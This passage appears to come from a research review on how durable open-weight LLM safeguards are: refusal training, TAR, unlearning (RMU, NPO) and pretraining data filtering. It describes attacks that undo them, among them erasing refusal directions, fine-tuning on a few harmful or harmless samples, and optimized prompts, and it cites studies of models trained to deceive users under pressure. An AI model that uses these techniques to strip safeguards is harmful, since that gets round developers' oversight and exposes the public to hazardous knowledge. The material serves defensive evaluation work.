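Other defenses simulate the attack that erases a model's refusal direction. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) introduced ReFAT, which trains a model to refuse while that direction is removed from its activations. ReFAT recalculates the direction every four training steps because it can shift as the model learns.

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, built erasure of the refusal direction into a loop like TAR's. At each step, their method, ART, finds the layer where this erasure does the most damage, then updates the original weights to make harmful replies less likely in the damaged model. They tested ART alone and on top of TAR, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the model answered after each attack.

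| Safeguard | After fine-tuning | After erasing the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| TAR and ART together | 43.0% | 67.0% |

Each method helped mostly against the attack used in its training. ART did nothing against fine-tuning. Combining the methods worked better against fine-tuning than either one alone, but the model still answered 43% of harmful requests. ART can also make a model too cautious. On a smaller model, Gemma-3-1B, it raised refusals of harmless requests from 0% to 11%. Kuo and colleagues concluded that really robust open-weight models would need defenses that eliminate harmful knowledge, because the methods they tested only suppress it.

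### Running the same attacks again

TAR's knowledge version had seemed close to doing that. In December 2024, Qi and colleagues tested its published biology model and a second defense, RepNoise, which pushes a model's activations on harmful questions and answers toward random noise. They did not test TAR's refusal version, whose reported benefit they considered marginal.

Qi and colleagues first repeated three of the original attacks on TAR. According to the original paper, two had failed completely and the third had raised the WMDP-Bio score to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the training data. The best run of each attack scored above 60%, close to the score of the model without a safeguard. They also tested RepNoise. According to its original paper, a model trained with RepNoise still refused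 over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. In two of the three settings that Qi and colleagues reran, the best of five attempts made the model about as harmful as an undefended one.

The original figures were accurate, and they fell within the range of the new runs. They just did not describe what an attacker can do. If an attack works with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts works is

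1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 20%, at least one of five attempts succeeds 67% of the time, and at least one of ten succeeds 89% of the time. The attacker keeps only the best result.

Averages can mislead in a similar way. The version of the TAR paper that Qi and colleagues examined reported a mean over 28 attacks, 20 of which were variations on fine-tuning with one dataset. Two of the 28 attacks, which trained a small add-on instead of all the weights, got past the defense. Suppose 26 attacks left a model at 30% and 2 brought it to 65%. The average of 32.5% would look reassuring, but an attacker could recover the knowledge with either of those two.

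Qi and colleagues also examined why some attacks on TAR had failed. In those attacks, the first few training steps produced enormous updates, which seemed to wreck the model. When they changed the attack to keep training stable, the score recovered reliably. The collapse in the failed attacks fits TAR's knowledge objective, which rewards a model for breaking down under fine-tuning. The recovery suggests that TAR had made the knowledge harder to restore with one kind of attack but had not removed it.

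Fine-tuning on harmless text supported the same conclusion. Training the TAR model only on its own retain-domain data, which should have contained nothing it was meant to forget, largely restored its WMDP-Bio score. Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on a hundred harmless examples largely restored its answers to harmful questions.

The hardening had side effects that the original tests missed. The TAR model's score on a set of grade-school math problems fell from 74% to about 5%. The model also answered more harmful requests in general, with the share rising from 22% to 32% on one test. Protecting one kind of knowledge had weakened the model's refusals, much as other fine-tuning does.

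Qi and colleagues leave open the possibility of durable safeguards. They want developers to state which attacks a safeguard resists and for how long, as ratings for safes do. One such rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes.

### Searching for the worst attack

TamperBench applies that advice to refusal. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models against nine attacks, including fine-tuning on harmful data, fine-tuning on harmless data and changes to internal activations. For each model and attack, they tried 40 configurations (roughly 7,500 runs in total) and kept the one with the highest StrongREJECT score that stayed within their limit on lost ability.

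All 21 models had a worst-case StrongREJECT score above 0.74. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defenses, including TAR, ReFAT and circuit breaking. TAR did best of the five, with a worst case 0.12 below the undefended model's 0.88. But even before any attack, it scored about 18% on the general-ability test, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Most of that loss came from wrong answers, and some came from answers in the wrong format. The limit on lost ability is measured from the defended model's own score, so an attacker who broke TAR would get a compliant model much less competent than the undefended one.

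Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defenses to three base models themselves. On the two chat models, four defenses changed the average score after malicious attacks by at most 0.04. Two others severely damaged the Llama models, which still scored at least 0.70 after the attacks. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. Larger size didn't seem to help either. In a smaller trial, fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples brought the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 to 0.93.

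The benchmark is much harder on defenses than the papers that introduced them, and I would give its results more weight for that reason.

 It covers refusal only, though, so it cannot show whether a hardened knowledge safeguard would have done better under the same search.

### Hardening a model against deception

Refusal is only one disposition that developers might want to make durable. Tang and Khanna (2026) studied another in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, using two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, QwQ and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. Both models answer a factual question correctly in a neutral setting but agree with a user's false belief when instructed to please the user. The models retain the correct answer in both settings, so the researchers had to change when the models give it.

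One of their methods trains the model to respond under pressure as it does without pressure. On test questions, the rate of deceptive answers fell from 71.1% to 1.1% on QwQ and from 63.1% to 4.9% on R1. Fine-tuning on ten deceptive examples then raised it to 65.2% on QwQ and 82.5% on R1. Ten examples based on entirely new questions raised it about as much. As a control, Tang and Khanna gave the original models the same kind of fine-tuning and looked only at questions those models had answered honestly. The models became deceptive on 44% and 31% of those questions, so the attack mostly revived an old disposition rather than teaching a new one.

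They then added a term, modeled on TAR, that simulates the attack and trains the attacked model to stay honest. After ten deceptive examples, the rate was only 4.0% on QwQ and 10.7% on R1. But by twenty-five examples the defense had failed on QwQ, and a more aggressive attack brought the rates back up to 72.9% and 49.5%.

Their explanation also applies to refusal. Let *L* be the loss for honest answers, *g* the gradient of the attacker's loss and η the size of a training step. One step of the attack changes *L* by approximately

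−η · ⟨∇*L*, *g*⟩

When the two gradients point in opposing directions, the product in angle brackets is negative and the attack makes honest answers less likely. Honest and deceptive answers to the same question compete directly, so their gradients oppose each other almost by definition, as do the gradients for refusing and complying. Hardening has to find weights from which the attacker's steps do little damage despite this conflict, including steps larger than those it simulated.

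The hardened models also followed their instructions less often. QwQ originally followed 94.2% of a set of harmless instructions from the system prompt, the standing directions that a developer gives a model. It followed 74.8% after the deception training and 70.6% after hardening. Tang and Khanna developed another method that removes deception without this loss, but ten examples undid its effect too, and they have not yet combined it with hardening.

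### The defenders' reply

Tamirisa and colleagues answered several of the criticisms in a revised version of their paper. Their safeguard had shown a weakness when testers used the chat format. They traced it to biology text that had slipped into the data meant to preserve ability, and removing that text eliminated the weakness. Qi and colleagues confirmed the fix, but found that the corrected model often replied with nonsense to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" Tamirisa and colleagues also attributed the favorable results of their first tests to a software fault, which had caused the test attacks to present data in orders already used in training. After they corrected the fault, protection still lasted for 500 steps in nearly all of their attacks, but at 1,000 steps it varied between runs.

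Their broader reply is that defenders can buy more protection with more computing power, and can patch weaknesses as testers find them. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) pursues the first idea. A newer approach tries to get the protection more cheaply, by training against the worst small shift in the weights instead of a full simulated attack:

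min over *θ* of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of *L*(*θ* + δ)

Here δ is the shift and ρ its maximum size. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports that an unlearning method of this kind matched TAR's robustness with far less compute. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that the method's benefits were inconsistent and that changing how unlearning alters the model's activations worked better. In one of its cybersecurity tests, a relearning attack raised accuracy only from 25.9% to 31.6%.

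Defenders also have a good case that worst-case tests miss some benefits. Hossain and colleagues tried a weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data, and tuned two defenses to resist it. One of them, Booster, cut the StrongREJECT score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Neither defense kept the score below 0.82 under the full attack. Such a defense would still help a company that accidentally includes a little harmful text in its training data, as well as the people who use its chatbot. Tang and Khanna likewise found that 100 steps of training on honest answers hardly brought deception back.

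### Whether either goal is easier to harden

By the defenders' own figures, knowledge removal is easier to make durable than refusal. TAR kept most of the biology score from coming back but only slightly reduced harmful compliance, and later refusal defenses have mostly shown small gains against fine-tuning. A plausible reason is that a knowledge safeguard can let the attacked model produce nonsense on the forget domain, while a refusal safeguard has to keep the model coherent.

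The independent tests greatly narrow that advantage. TAR's biology result did not hold across five runs of the same attack, and *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) found that none of the unlearning methods it tested could prevent relearning once the attacker searched over enough settings. None of these studies hardened both kinds of safeguard equally and then attacked them equally persistently, so the size of any remaining difference is unknown. Hardening has made some knowledge safeguards more resistant to attackers with small budgets, but neither kind has reliably stopped attackers who can retry with different settings.

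## The view that unlearning is close to refusal training

The usual goal of unlearning is to make a model do badly in the forget domain, whether or not the facts are still in the weights. The model could meet this goal by losing each of several thousand facts, which probably depend on many different weights, or by using one mechanism that reacts to the subject and garbles whatever the model writes next. The mechanism requires a much smaller change, which developers favor because they also train the model to stay the same in the retain domain.

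If most unlearning works this way, an unlearned model is much like a model that refuses. Both react to a subject by blocking the answer, though the refusing model apologizes and the unlearned model produces nonsense or a wrong guess. Disabling the mechanism makes all the blocked facts accessible again, so an attacker only has to elicit the knowledge rather than reteach it.

### Ten samples of general biology

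In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested unlearning and refusal training against the same attacks. They used three versions of Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight chat model. The first was a published model protected with RMU, which pushes activations on forget-domain text toward a random vector. They trained the second with negative preference optimization (NPO), which lowers the probability a model gives to forget-domain answers. The third had refusal training on the same topics.

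The table gives accuracy on the full WMDP-Bio test, in the standard letter format. Without a safeguard, Zephyr-7B scored 64.4%.

| Safeguard | Before attack | After fine-tuning on ten samples | After erasing directions | With an optimized prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 64.7% | 53.9% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 45.1% | 46.0% |
| Refusal training | 27.9% | 57.0% | 50.7% | 49.0% |

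The ten samples came from a collection of general biology papers. The collection excludes the papers used to write the test questions and uses keywords to filter out the topics those questions cover. After training on the samples, the RMU model answered about 400 more of the 1,273 questions correctly. Ten papers on other topics can't contain 400 answers, so most of that knowledge must already have been in the weights. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell by less than two percentage points.

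The attack recovered 92% of the points that RMU had taken away, 80% of those taken away by refusal training and 66% of those taken away by NPO. RMU was therefore easier to reverse than refusal training. Łucki and colleagues saw signs of deeper unlearning in NPO, but it had lowered the MMLU score from 58.1% to 52.1%, while RMU had lowered it by only one point.

Erasing directions is even better evidence that the knowledge survived, because it adds no text. The attack compares activations in the unlearned and original models and removes the difference, much as other researchers had removed the refusal direction. It brought the RMU model slightly above its original score. Versions of the attack that didn't need the original model did less well but still reached 53% to 55%.

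The researchers also looked at how RMU blocks an answer. In one example, the activations looked normal until the first part of the word "virulence". After that, the activations for nearly every token closely resembled one another, as if dominated by the same noise. The trigger is crude and can also disrupt harmless answers. When asked how to protect oneself from bacteria, the model began with sensible advice about washing hands and then broke down into fragments.

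The refusal baseline may make the two safeguards look more alike than they are. Its training paired each hazardous question with a refusal as the preferred reply and the correct answer as the rejected one. This directly makes the correct answer less likely, as NPO does, which probably explains why the refusal-trained model scored near chance even when it had to choose a letter. A model with broader refusal training might have kept a high score.

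### Testing facts the attacker never supplied

The argument from ten samples depends on judging what those samples could have taught. Deeb and Roger designed their test so that nobody has to make that judgment:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that are independent, so that learning some of them doesn't help anyone guess the others.
2. Apply unlearning to all of them.
3. Divide them at random into a training group and a held-out group.
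4. Fine-tune the unlearned model on the training group, which stands for what an attacker might know.
5. Measure its accuracy on the held-out group.

Suppose the facts are the opening years of 1,000 small railway stations, and each question has four possible answers. The original model gets 80% right. After unlearning, it gets 25%, which is chance. The attacker fine-tunes it on 800 of the stations and tests it on the other 200.

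If unlearning has erased the years, the model can only guess, and it should get about 50 of the 200 right, with a standard deviation of about 6. Training on the 800 stations in the training group can't improve its guesses, because one station's opening year can't be inferred from another's. If the model gets 140 right, that is 90 more than expected, or almost 15 standard deviations, so luck can't explain it. The attacker didn't supply the years of the held-out stations, so they must have come from the weights.

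The same argument works in general. Let *T* be the training group, *Y* the answers to the held-out questions, *U*(*θ*) the unlearned weights and *A* the attacked model. Fine-tuning produces *A* from *U*(*θ*), *T* and some randomness, and processing information can't add to it. So

*I*(*A*; *Y*) ≤ *I*(*U*(*θ*), *T*; *Y*)

where *I* is mutual information, as before. If the unlearned weights and the training group together carry no information about the held-out answers, then the attacked model can't carry any either, however long the fine-tuning lasts.

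If the facts are independent, a rise in the held-out score therefore shows that the model still stored the held-out facts. A control model that never knew the facts, like the one in the plot-twist experiment, can confirm their independence, since its held-out score should stay near chance.

The absence of a rise is weaker evidence, because fine-tuning on the training group works by undoing something that hides both groups. If unlearning had hidden each fact separately, in its own part of the network, restoring 800 of them might not restore the other 200.

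### Results for facts learned in pretraining

Deeb and Roger used Llama 3 8B and four sets of facts:

- the years of major events in the 20th century;
- MMLU questions, grouped into fields that share little information;
- WMDP questions, with overlapping ones removed;
- birthdays of people with randomly generated names.

The model had learned the first three in pretraining, but the birthdays were invented, so the researchers taught it those by fine-tuning. In each case, they divided the forget domain into five groups of 157 questions, fine-tuned the model on four and tested it on the fifth. They used ordinary prose to unlearn the facts but multiple-choice questions to attack and test the model, so a method could not succeed just by disrupting one format.

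They tried RMU and two other methods. Gradient difference trains the model to predict forget-domain text badly and retain-domain text well. The other method trains it on false versions of each fact. The main results cover models that lost at most 5% of their accuracy in the retain domain, and use this measure:

recovery rate = held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after the attack / held-out accuracy of the original model after the same fine-tuning

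For all three methods, the recovery rate was at least 88% on the facts from pretraining. Stronger unlearning did not solve the problem. Applying RMU to the event years so strongly that retain accuracy fell to 25% ruined the model for other purposes, but the attack still recovered much of the forget-domain accuracy, so the years had not been removed.

The recovery rate counts lucky guesses, so it overstates how much knowledge the attack recovered. In the railway example, the rate would be 70/80, or 87.5%. Correcting both scores for guessing implies that the model knew 73% of the facts before unlearning and 60% after the attack, so the attack recovered about 82% of what the model had known. A model with no facts left would still have a recovery rate of 25/80, or 31%, by guessing.

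### The birthday correction

Deeb and Roger originally reported that their attack also recovered the birthdays. A reviewer then noticed that the dataset contained duplicate names with different birthdays. After Deeb and Roger fixed the dataset and reran the experiments, the recovery rate stayed high for RMU but fell below 35% for gradient difference and for training on false facts.

That is close to what complete removal would give. A model that had never learned the birthdays scored at most 31.2% after the same fine-tuning. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, which seems likely because it was trained on them, that score would correspond to a recovery rate of about 32%.

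In another experiment, the researchers stored birthdays in the first half of the network's layers and then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half, which guaranteed that the facts were still there. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and the attack quickly raised it to 83%. Since the test can find hidden birthdays, its failure to find them in the main experiment is reasonable evidence that two of the methods had removed them.

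Facts learned during fine-tuning may be easier to remove because fine-tuning stores them more superficially, as Jain and colleagues' work on wrappers suggests. A fact learned during pretraining may have appeared in hundreds of documents, in many phrasings.

This matters because many unlearning tests use synthetic facts. TOFU, a popular benchmark, fine-tunes a model on the lives of 200 invented authors and then tests whether a method can make it forget some of them. Invented facts are convenient because the model can't have learned them anywhere else. But a method that removes facts about an invented author may only hide real knowledge of virology. Failure on synthetic facts is more informative than success, because a method that can't remove these easier facts will probably do no better on real ones. The evidence for this difference comes from one dataset of birthdays, so nobody knows how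 far results on synthetic facts usually differ from results on real ones.

### The form of the sentence

In 2025 and 2026, researchers studied which harmless fine-tuning data restores unlearned knowledge. In *BLUR*, Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) prepared texts at three levels of relevance to the unlearned material. For a model that had unlearned the Harry Potter books, the texts were a passage about Harry, general material on wizards and magic, and *lorem ipsum*, a meaningless filler text. All three restored some knowledge, and the more relevant texts restored more.

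Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found a flaw in this comparison. The more relevant datasets were sometimes larger, so the models trained on them got more training steps. When the researchers used the same number of steps for every dataset and compared the best results reached during training, the advantage of relevant text largely disappeared. For Harry Potter, the filler did about as well as the passage about Harry.

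Both teams measured recovery by how closely the wording of a reply matched the original model's. A model that has been writing gibberish can score higher just by writing fluent sentences again, even if they are wrong. So the filler result may partly reflect restored fluency.

Yoon and colleagues used a stricter measure in their main experiment, on TOFU. The model had to forget ten authors, and a reply counted as recovery only if it contained the author's exact full name. One fine-tuning set contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. Another contained questions about the full names of different authors, worded almost the same as the test questions. Fine-tuning on the second set consistently restored more of the forgotten names, even though that set didn't mention the forgotten authors. In one comparison, it restored names after a few updates, while the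 first set never did.

They explain this by dividing each answer into a template ("The full name of the author is") and the name itself. Unlearning made the template much less likely but affected the name less. The chance of the correct answer is roughly

P(answer) = P(template) · P(name | template)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the two factors start at 0.95 and 0.90, for a product of 0.86. Unlearning reduces them to 0.01 and 0.60, so the model gives the name less than 1% of the time. Training on other authors' names raises the first factor back to 0.95. The model then gives the name 57% of the time, although this training did not include it.

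Refusal training has a similar weakness because it mostly changes the first few words of a reply. But Yoon and colleagues report that refusal-style training was far more vulnerable to this attack than the unlearning methods.

To remedy this, they rewrote the forget-domain questions in many different forms before unlearning. Because there was no single template to suppress, training had to suppress the names too. After 50 steps of this unlearning, the same attack recovered nothing, and the model kept more of its knowledge of the other authors. However, these facts were invented and taught by fine-tuning, so the birthday correction is a reason to test whether the result also holds for facts from pretraining.

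### The dispute over unrelated examples

Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict the ten-sample result in *Beyond forgetting*. They fine-tuned unlearned models on three kinds of text. A small number of samples from the forget domain fully restored the lost knowledge, and so did samples from a closely related domain, but irrelevant samples from Wikipedia did not.

Much of the contradiction comes from the two studies labeling the same data differently. Dang and colleagues use "related" for WMDP's retain set, which for biology consists of general biology papers, because the papers are about biology. Łucki and colleagues took their ten "unrelated" samples from the same set and called them that because they don't contain the answers to the test. Both descriptions are right, and both studies found that these papers bring the knowledge back.

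The Wikipedia text plausibly failed because developers had used Wikipedia articles during unlearning as the text on which the model's behavior should stay the same. The model therefore already handled such articles normally, and more training on them would have changed it little. By contrast, if a paper on ordinary bacteria triggers the suppression, the model predicts the text badly, and fine-tuning it to predict the text better weakens the mechanism that also hides the hazardous facts.

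The filler text that worked for Harry Potter fits this explanation less well. But that experiment used different unlearning methods, which lower the probability of text directly, and it scored wording rather than whether answers were correct. Which harmless text works probably depends on how the unlearning method hides the knowledge.

An attacker needs only text from the right field to undo the safeguard, and that text can be harmless and easy to find. A company that fine-tunes an unlearned model for a biology course could easily undo the safeguard too, though one that fine-tunes it for customer service may not.

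Dang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on one unlearned field restored knowledge of another. They unlearned biology and cybersecurity together, using a close relative of RMU. Fine-tuning on five forget-domain samples about cybersecurity then raised the WMDP-Bio score from 26.8% to 58.1%, compared with 63.9% for the original model. This resembles the Deeb and Roger test, with cybersecurity as the training group and biology as the held-out group. Since text about computer security can't teach virology, the result suggests that a single mechanism was hiding knowledge of both fields.

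Their main experiments link unlearning and refusal more closely by replacing the random vector with one that represents a concept. With a refusal vector, Llama-3-8B's average WMDP score fell from 58.7% to 31.8%, and its refusal rate on harmless instructions rose from 3.8% to 100%. Almost the same training procedure can therefore produce noise or refusals, depending on which vector it pushes the activations toward. They concede that their methods may mask knowledge without erasing it.

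### Resistance to prompts

Defenders of unlearning can reply that it was meant to stop jailbreaks and may still do that better than refusal training. Łucki and colleagues tried rewording, translation and other simple jailbreaks on the RMU model, and most did little. Supplying the opening words of the reply, which works well against ordinary refusals, also failed. Even after part of a correct answer, the model went back to producing nonsense.

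Answers were also harder to recover from the unlearned models' internal activations. Reading answers from the intermediate layers scored 48.2% on the refusal-trained model, but only 38.6% with NPO and 31.8% with RMU. Unlearning had disrupted the path from stored fact to answer much more thoroughly than refusal training had, even though the facts remained in the weights.

The advantage shrank when they searched automatically for text to place before each question. The best text raised the RMU model's accuracy to 53.9% and the refusal-trained model's to 49.0%. The search needed access to the weights, so customers of a hosted model could not run it on that model, but they might develop an attack on an open model and reuse it. Questions altered to get past the small RMU model also raised the accuracy of a larger model protected in the same way.

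Those scores overstate what an attacker would gain. With the optimized text, the RMU model often conversed fluently but gave wrong, overconfident answers, so it could pick the right multiple-choice option more often without becoming a reliable source of advice. Unlearning is therefore a useful extra layer against jailbreaks for a company that keeps its weights private. If the weights are open, an attacker can fine-tune the model instead of relying on prompts.

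### Whether removal is possible

These failures don't show that removal is impossible. The corrected birthday experiment is evidence that unlearning can remove some facts, and NPO's partial resistance suggests that some methods remove knowledge more thoroughly than others. Simply varying the wording also made unlearning more durable.

*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) goes further and describes its results as almost irreversible forgetting. In one test, the unlearned model started with none of 20 questions right, and an attack recovered little beyond the facts it supplied. A rival method designed to resist relearning did much worse, with its forget-domain score rising to 58% after fine-tuning on harmless data. The result is promising, but TAR's published results also looked strong until other researchers varied the attacks.

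A single kind of attack can miss knowledge that a model still has. Dang and colleagues unlearned biology in one model by pushing its activations toward a vector for truthfulness. Fine-tuning that model on five forget-domain samples left its WMDP-Bio score at 25.3%, but erasing directions from its activations raised the score to 62.8%, almost the same as the original model's.

To show convincingly that unlearning removed knowledge, a study would need to test facts the model learned in pretraining, use held-out questions, and try several unrelated kinds of attack, each carefully tuned. The methods tested most thoroughly so far have not passed. Filtering the data before pretraining avoids the risk that knowledge is hidden rather than removed, because the model never learns it.

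## The view that knowledge a model never learned is much harder to restore

Training on ten examples can undo a model's refusals because all ten teach the same rule, which is to comply. But ten examples about a subject the model has never read about teach it only about ten facts. If no fact about the subject helps to work out another, an attacker who wants the model to know several thousand of them has to supply every one.

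O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for scientific knowledge because such knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the training documents. They doubt that filtering can prevent a general tendency such as trying to comply with harmful requests, because a model can do that without any precise knowledge.

### Counting the missing facts

Take the 1,000 railway stations again, each with four possible opening years, and a model that has never read about any of them. It can only guess, so it gets about 250 right. If an attacker fine-tunes it on ten stations, it should know those ten and guess the other 990, for a total of about 258. To reach 800, the attacker has to teach it *x* opening years, where

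*x* + (1,000 − *x*) / 4 = 800

That makes *x* about 733, whereas far fewer stations might be enough to bring back years that unlearning had only hidden.

The inequality behind Deeb and Roger's test gives the same result in general form. When the safeguarded weights carry no information about the answers, it reduces to

*I*(*A*; *Y*) ≤ *I*(*T*; *Y*)

so whatever the attacked model *A* knows about the answers *Y* must have come from the attacker's data *T*.

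But real facts are seldom independent. Suppose the 1,000 stations lie on 80 lines, and all the stations on a line opened in the same year. A model that has learned from timetables which stations are on which line needs only one date per line, so 80 examples could teach it all 1,000 opening years. The attacker therefore has to supply at most as many facts as are missing, and possibly far fewer if the model already knows related facts.

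Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, give a harmless example of how much a model can learn from related text. They trained small models on children's stories, leaving out some topics. A model that had never seen stories about deadlines predicted such stories as well as an ordinary model does after 65% of its training. Most of what it needed, such as grammar and how stories usually go, was in the other stories.

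The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size when the researchers trained models of up to 5 billion parameters on web text and scientific papers. They speculate that a small model improves on any subject mainly by learning how language works in general, which it can also learn from text on other subjects. A larger model would already have learned most of this, so more of its improvement would come from details found only in text on the subject.

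A model can also learn a surprising amount from traces of a subject. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had some basic French, although its training documents were in English and contained only occasional French phrases. If a filter misses a few sentences about a subject, the model may therefore know more about it than one would expect from the number of documents deleted.

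### Filtering biology out of the training text

O'Brien and colleagues pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each and varied how they filtered the text. The first 500 billion tokens came from the web. The last 50 billion included much more scientific writing and many examples of questions and instructions.

Their filter has two stages:

1. A list of 6,178 technical terms, which another language model extracted from papers in the forget domain. Documents with fewer than two of these terms go straight into the training set, as about 92% did.
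2. A classifier, trained on about 198,000 labeled documents, which reads the remaining documents and discards those it rates as too close to the forget domain.

The strong version of the filter skips the classifier and discards every document with two or more listed terms. It removed 8.4% of the documents from the first phase of training and 9.4% from the last. The weak version made the same cut in the first phase but used the classifier in the last, where it removed only 5.0%. In one test, the word list caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant, so the strong filter probably removed more harmless text than hazardous text. Even running both stages on all the data would have added less than 1% to the training compute.

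The table gives accuracy before any attack. The biology scores come from the robust subset of WMDP-Bio and from the version that doesn't show the answer options.

| Model | Biology, robust subset | Biology, options not shown | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

Without the answer options, both filtered models scored about as well as chance. With the options, they still scored 9 or 10 points above chance, perhaps because they could rule out unlikely answers or because general biology helped. The unfiltered model didn't know much either. By the guessing formula, its score of 43.0% means that it knew the answers to about 24% of the robust questions. O'Brien and colleagues had stopped at models that scored just above 50% on the full test and used the rest of their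 computing budget for filtering experiments, so the results don't show how much knowledge filtering would remove from a model that knew much more biology.

A filtered model might also score badly because the filter removed practice questions along with the biology. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the unfiltered model and a filtered one on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice questions, after filtering the questions with the same word list. Both models gained about 2 points on the robust subset. The filtered model was still about 10 points behind, so unfamiliarity with the format explains little of the gap.

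The study compared the filtered models with versions of the unfiltered model that had undergone circuit breaking, either alone or with extra training to withstand disturbances to the model's activations. Before tampering, neither approach was clearly better. The circuit-broken models scored lower on multiple-choice questions, and the filtered models scored lower when the options weren't shown.

### An attack that contained the answers

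The difference appeared under fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues trained each model on the WMDP-Bio forget set, which contains 24,453 papers, including the ones experts used to write the test questions. The attack made two passes through the papers, totaling 305 million tokens and 10,000 steps, more than three times as many steps as in any earlier attack they compared it with.

The filtered models resisted the attack better than the circuit-broken ones, by more than a factor of ten in the researchers' estimate. Since the attack data contained many of the answers, this is good evidence that training a model twice on a field's papers isn't enough to teach it the field. But the researchers describe filtering and circuit breaking as "useful – but not unbreakable", and Roland and colleagues, citing their work, expect that an attacker with substantially more data or computing power could partially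 restore the knowledge in filtered models.

O'Brien and colleagues found that altering the models' activations directly, using a small set of held-out questions, worked better than fine-tuning and raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores surprisingly far. The same attack failed when the questions came without answer options. The researchers suspect that it made the models better at guessing, which would fit the counting argument, since a small change to the activations can't supply thousands of missing facts.

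The experiment also favored the defense because the filter's terms came from the same collection of papers that experts had used to write the test. A developer who wanted to keep a model from helping with a real weapon would have to judge which documents mattered without such a collection to guide them.

Filtering and unlearning differ most clearly when models are fine-tuned on harmless text. O'Brien and colleagues repeated the long attack with Wikipedia articles in place of the biology papers. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' biology scores didn't change. A company could therefore adapt a filtered model to unrelated work without accidentally restoring the hazardous knowledge, but it would have no such assurance if its data covered the missing subject.

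O'Brien and colleagues tested whether false beliefs might be harder to undo than ignorance, since an attacker would have to correct them before teaching the truth. They had a language model rewrite the forget-domain papers in two ways and mixed the results into the last phase of pretraining. One version contained errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice, and the other replaced much of the content with high-school cell biology. The models trained on these texts were slightly slower to relearn the multiple-choice answers under fine-tuning. On other tests they did no better than models with filtering alone, and they often scored higher on biology before any attack.

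The researchers had not expected this, since a model shouldn't learn facts from false statements. They suggest that the rewritten papers made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better. They also altered each paper separately, so the errors in different papers didn't support one another and may not have formed a consistent false picture. A smaller experiment by Anthropic had succeeded with false documents, so the approach may still work if the documents are written more carefully.

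### Filtering words instead of documents

Deleting whole documents discards useful text when only part of a document concerns the forget domain. For example, one article in Rathi and Radford's data is about growing vegetables in water and mentions food poisoning in a single sentence. A document filter must either keep that sentence or remove the whole article. Rathi and Radford instead trained a classifier to label individual tokens. It uses the text on both sides of each token because a word like "virus" may refer to a disease or a computer program.

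They tried two ways of using the labels. With loss masking, the model still reads the medical words but isn't trained to predict them. With removal, a placeholder also replaces those words, so the model never sees them. The forget domain was medicine, the nearest part of the retain domain was biology, and the models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. For the same loss of medical ability, models lost less biology ability when tokens were filtered than when whole documents were.

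Their best-known result is that token removal slowed the largest model's learning of medicine 7,000-fold, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering. These numbers come from the ratio

slowdown = *C* / *C*₀(*L*)

where *C* is the computing power used to pretrain the filtered model, *L* is that model's loss on medical text, and *C*₀(*L*) is the computing power at which an unfiltered model reaches the same loss. After its full training, the token-filtered model predicted medical text about as badly as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power.

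Such large ratios can correspond to moderate differences in loss, because a model's loss falls slowly as training gets longer. Suppose loss is proportional to *C*^−0.05, where *C* is training compute and the exponent is invented for illustration. A 7,000-fold slowdown would then make the filtered model's loss 56% higher than the unfiltered model's, and a 30-fold slowdown would make it 19% higher. Neither ratio measures how much work an attacker would need to restore the knowledge.

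The 1.8-billion-parameter models trained on data with medical content filtered out scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their scores in other sciences and the humanities barely changed, though token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores. When asked ordinary health questions, the token-filtered models often wrote nonsense, such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

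Rathi and Radford also fine-tuned their models, including one protected with RMU, on medical papers until each model's loss matched the unfiltered model's. At the largest size, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many training tokens as the RMU model, the loss-masked model 3 times as many, and the model with removed tokens 13 times as many.

Filtering methods differ in how well they resist tampering. Document filtering lasted only a little longer than unlearning here, although it had slowed the learning of medicine 30-fold. Removing individual words did much better. This may be because a document filter leaves many scattered medical sentences in the training text, and an attacker can build on what the model learned from them. RMU also did worse relative to filtering as the models grew, so filtering's advantage may be larger in models bigger than these.

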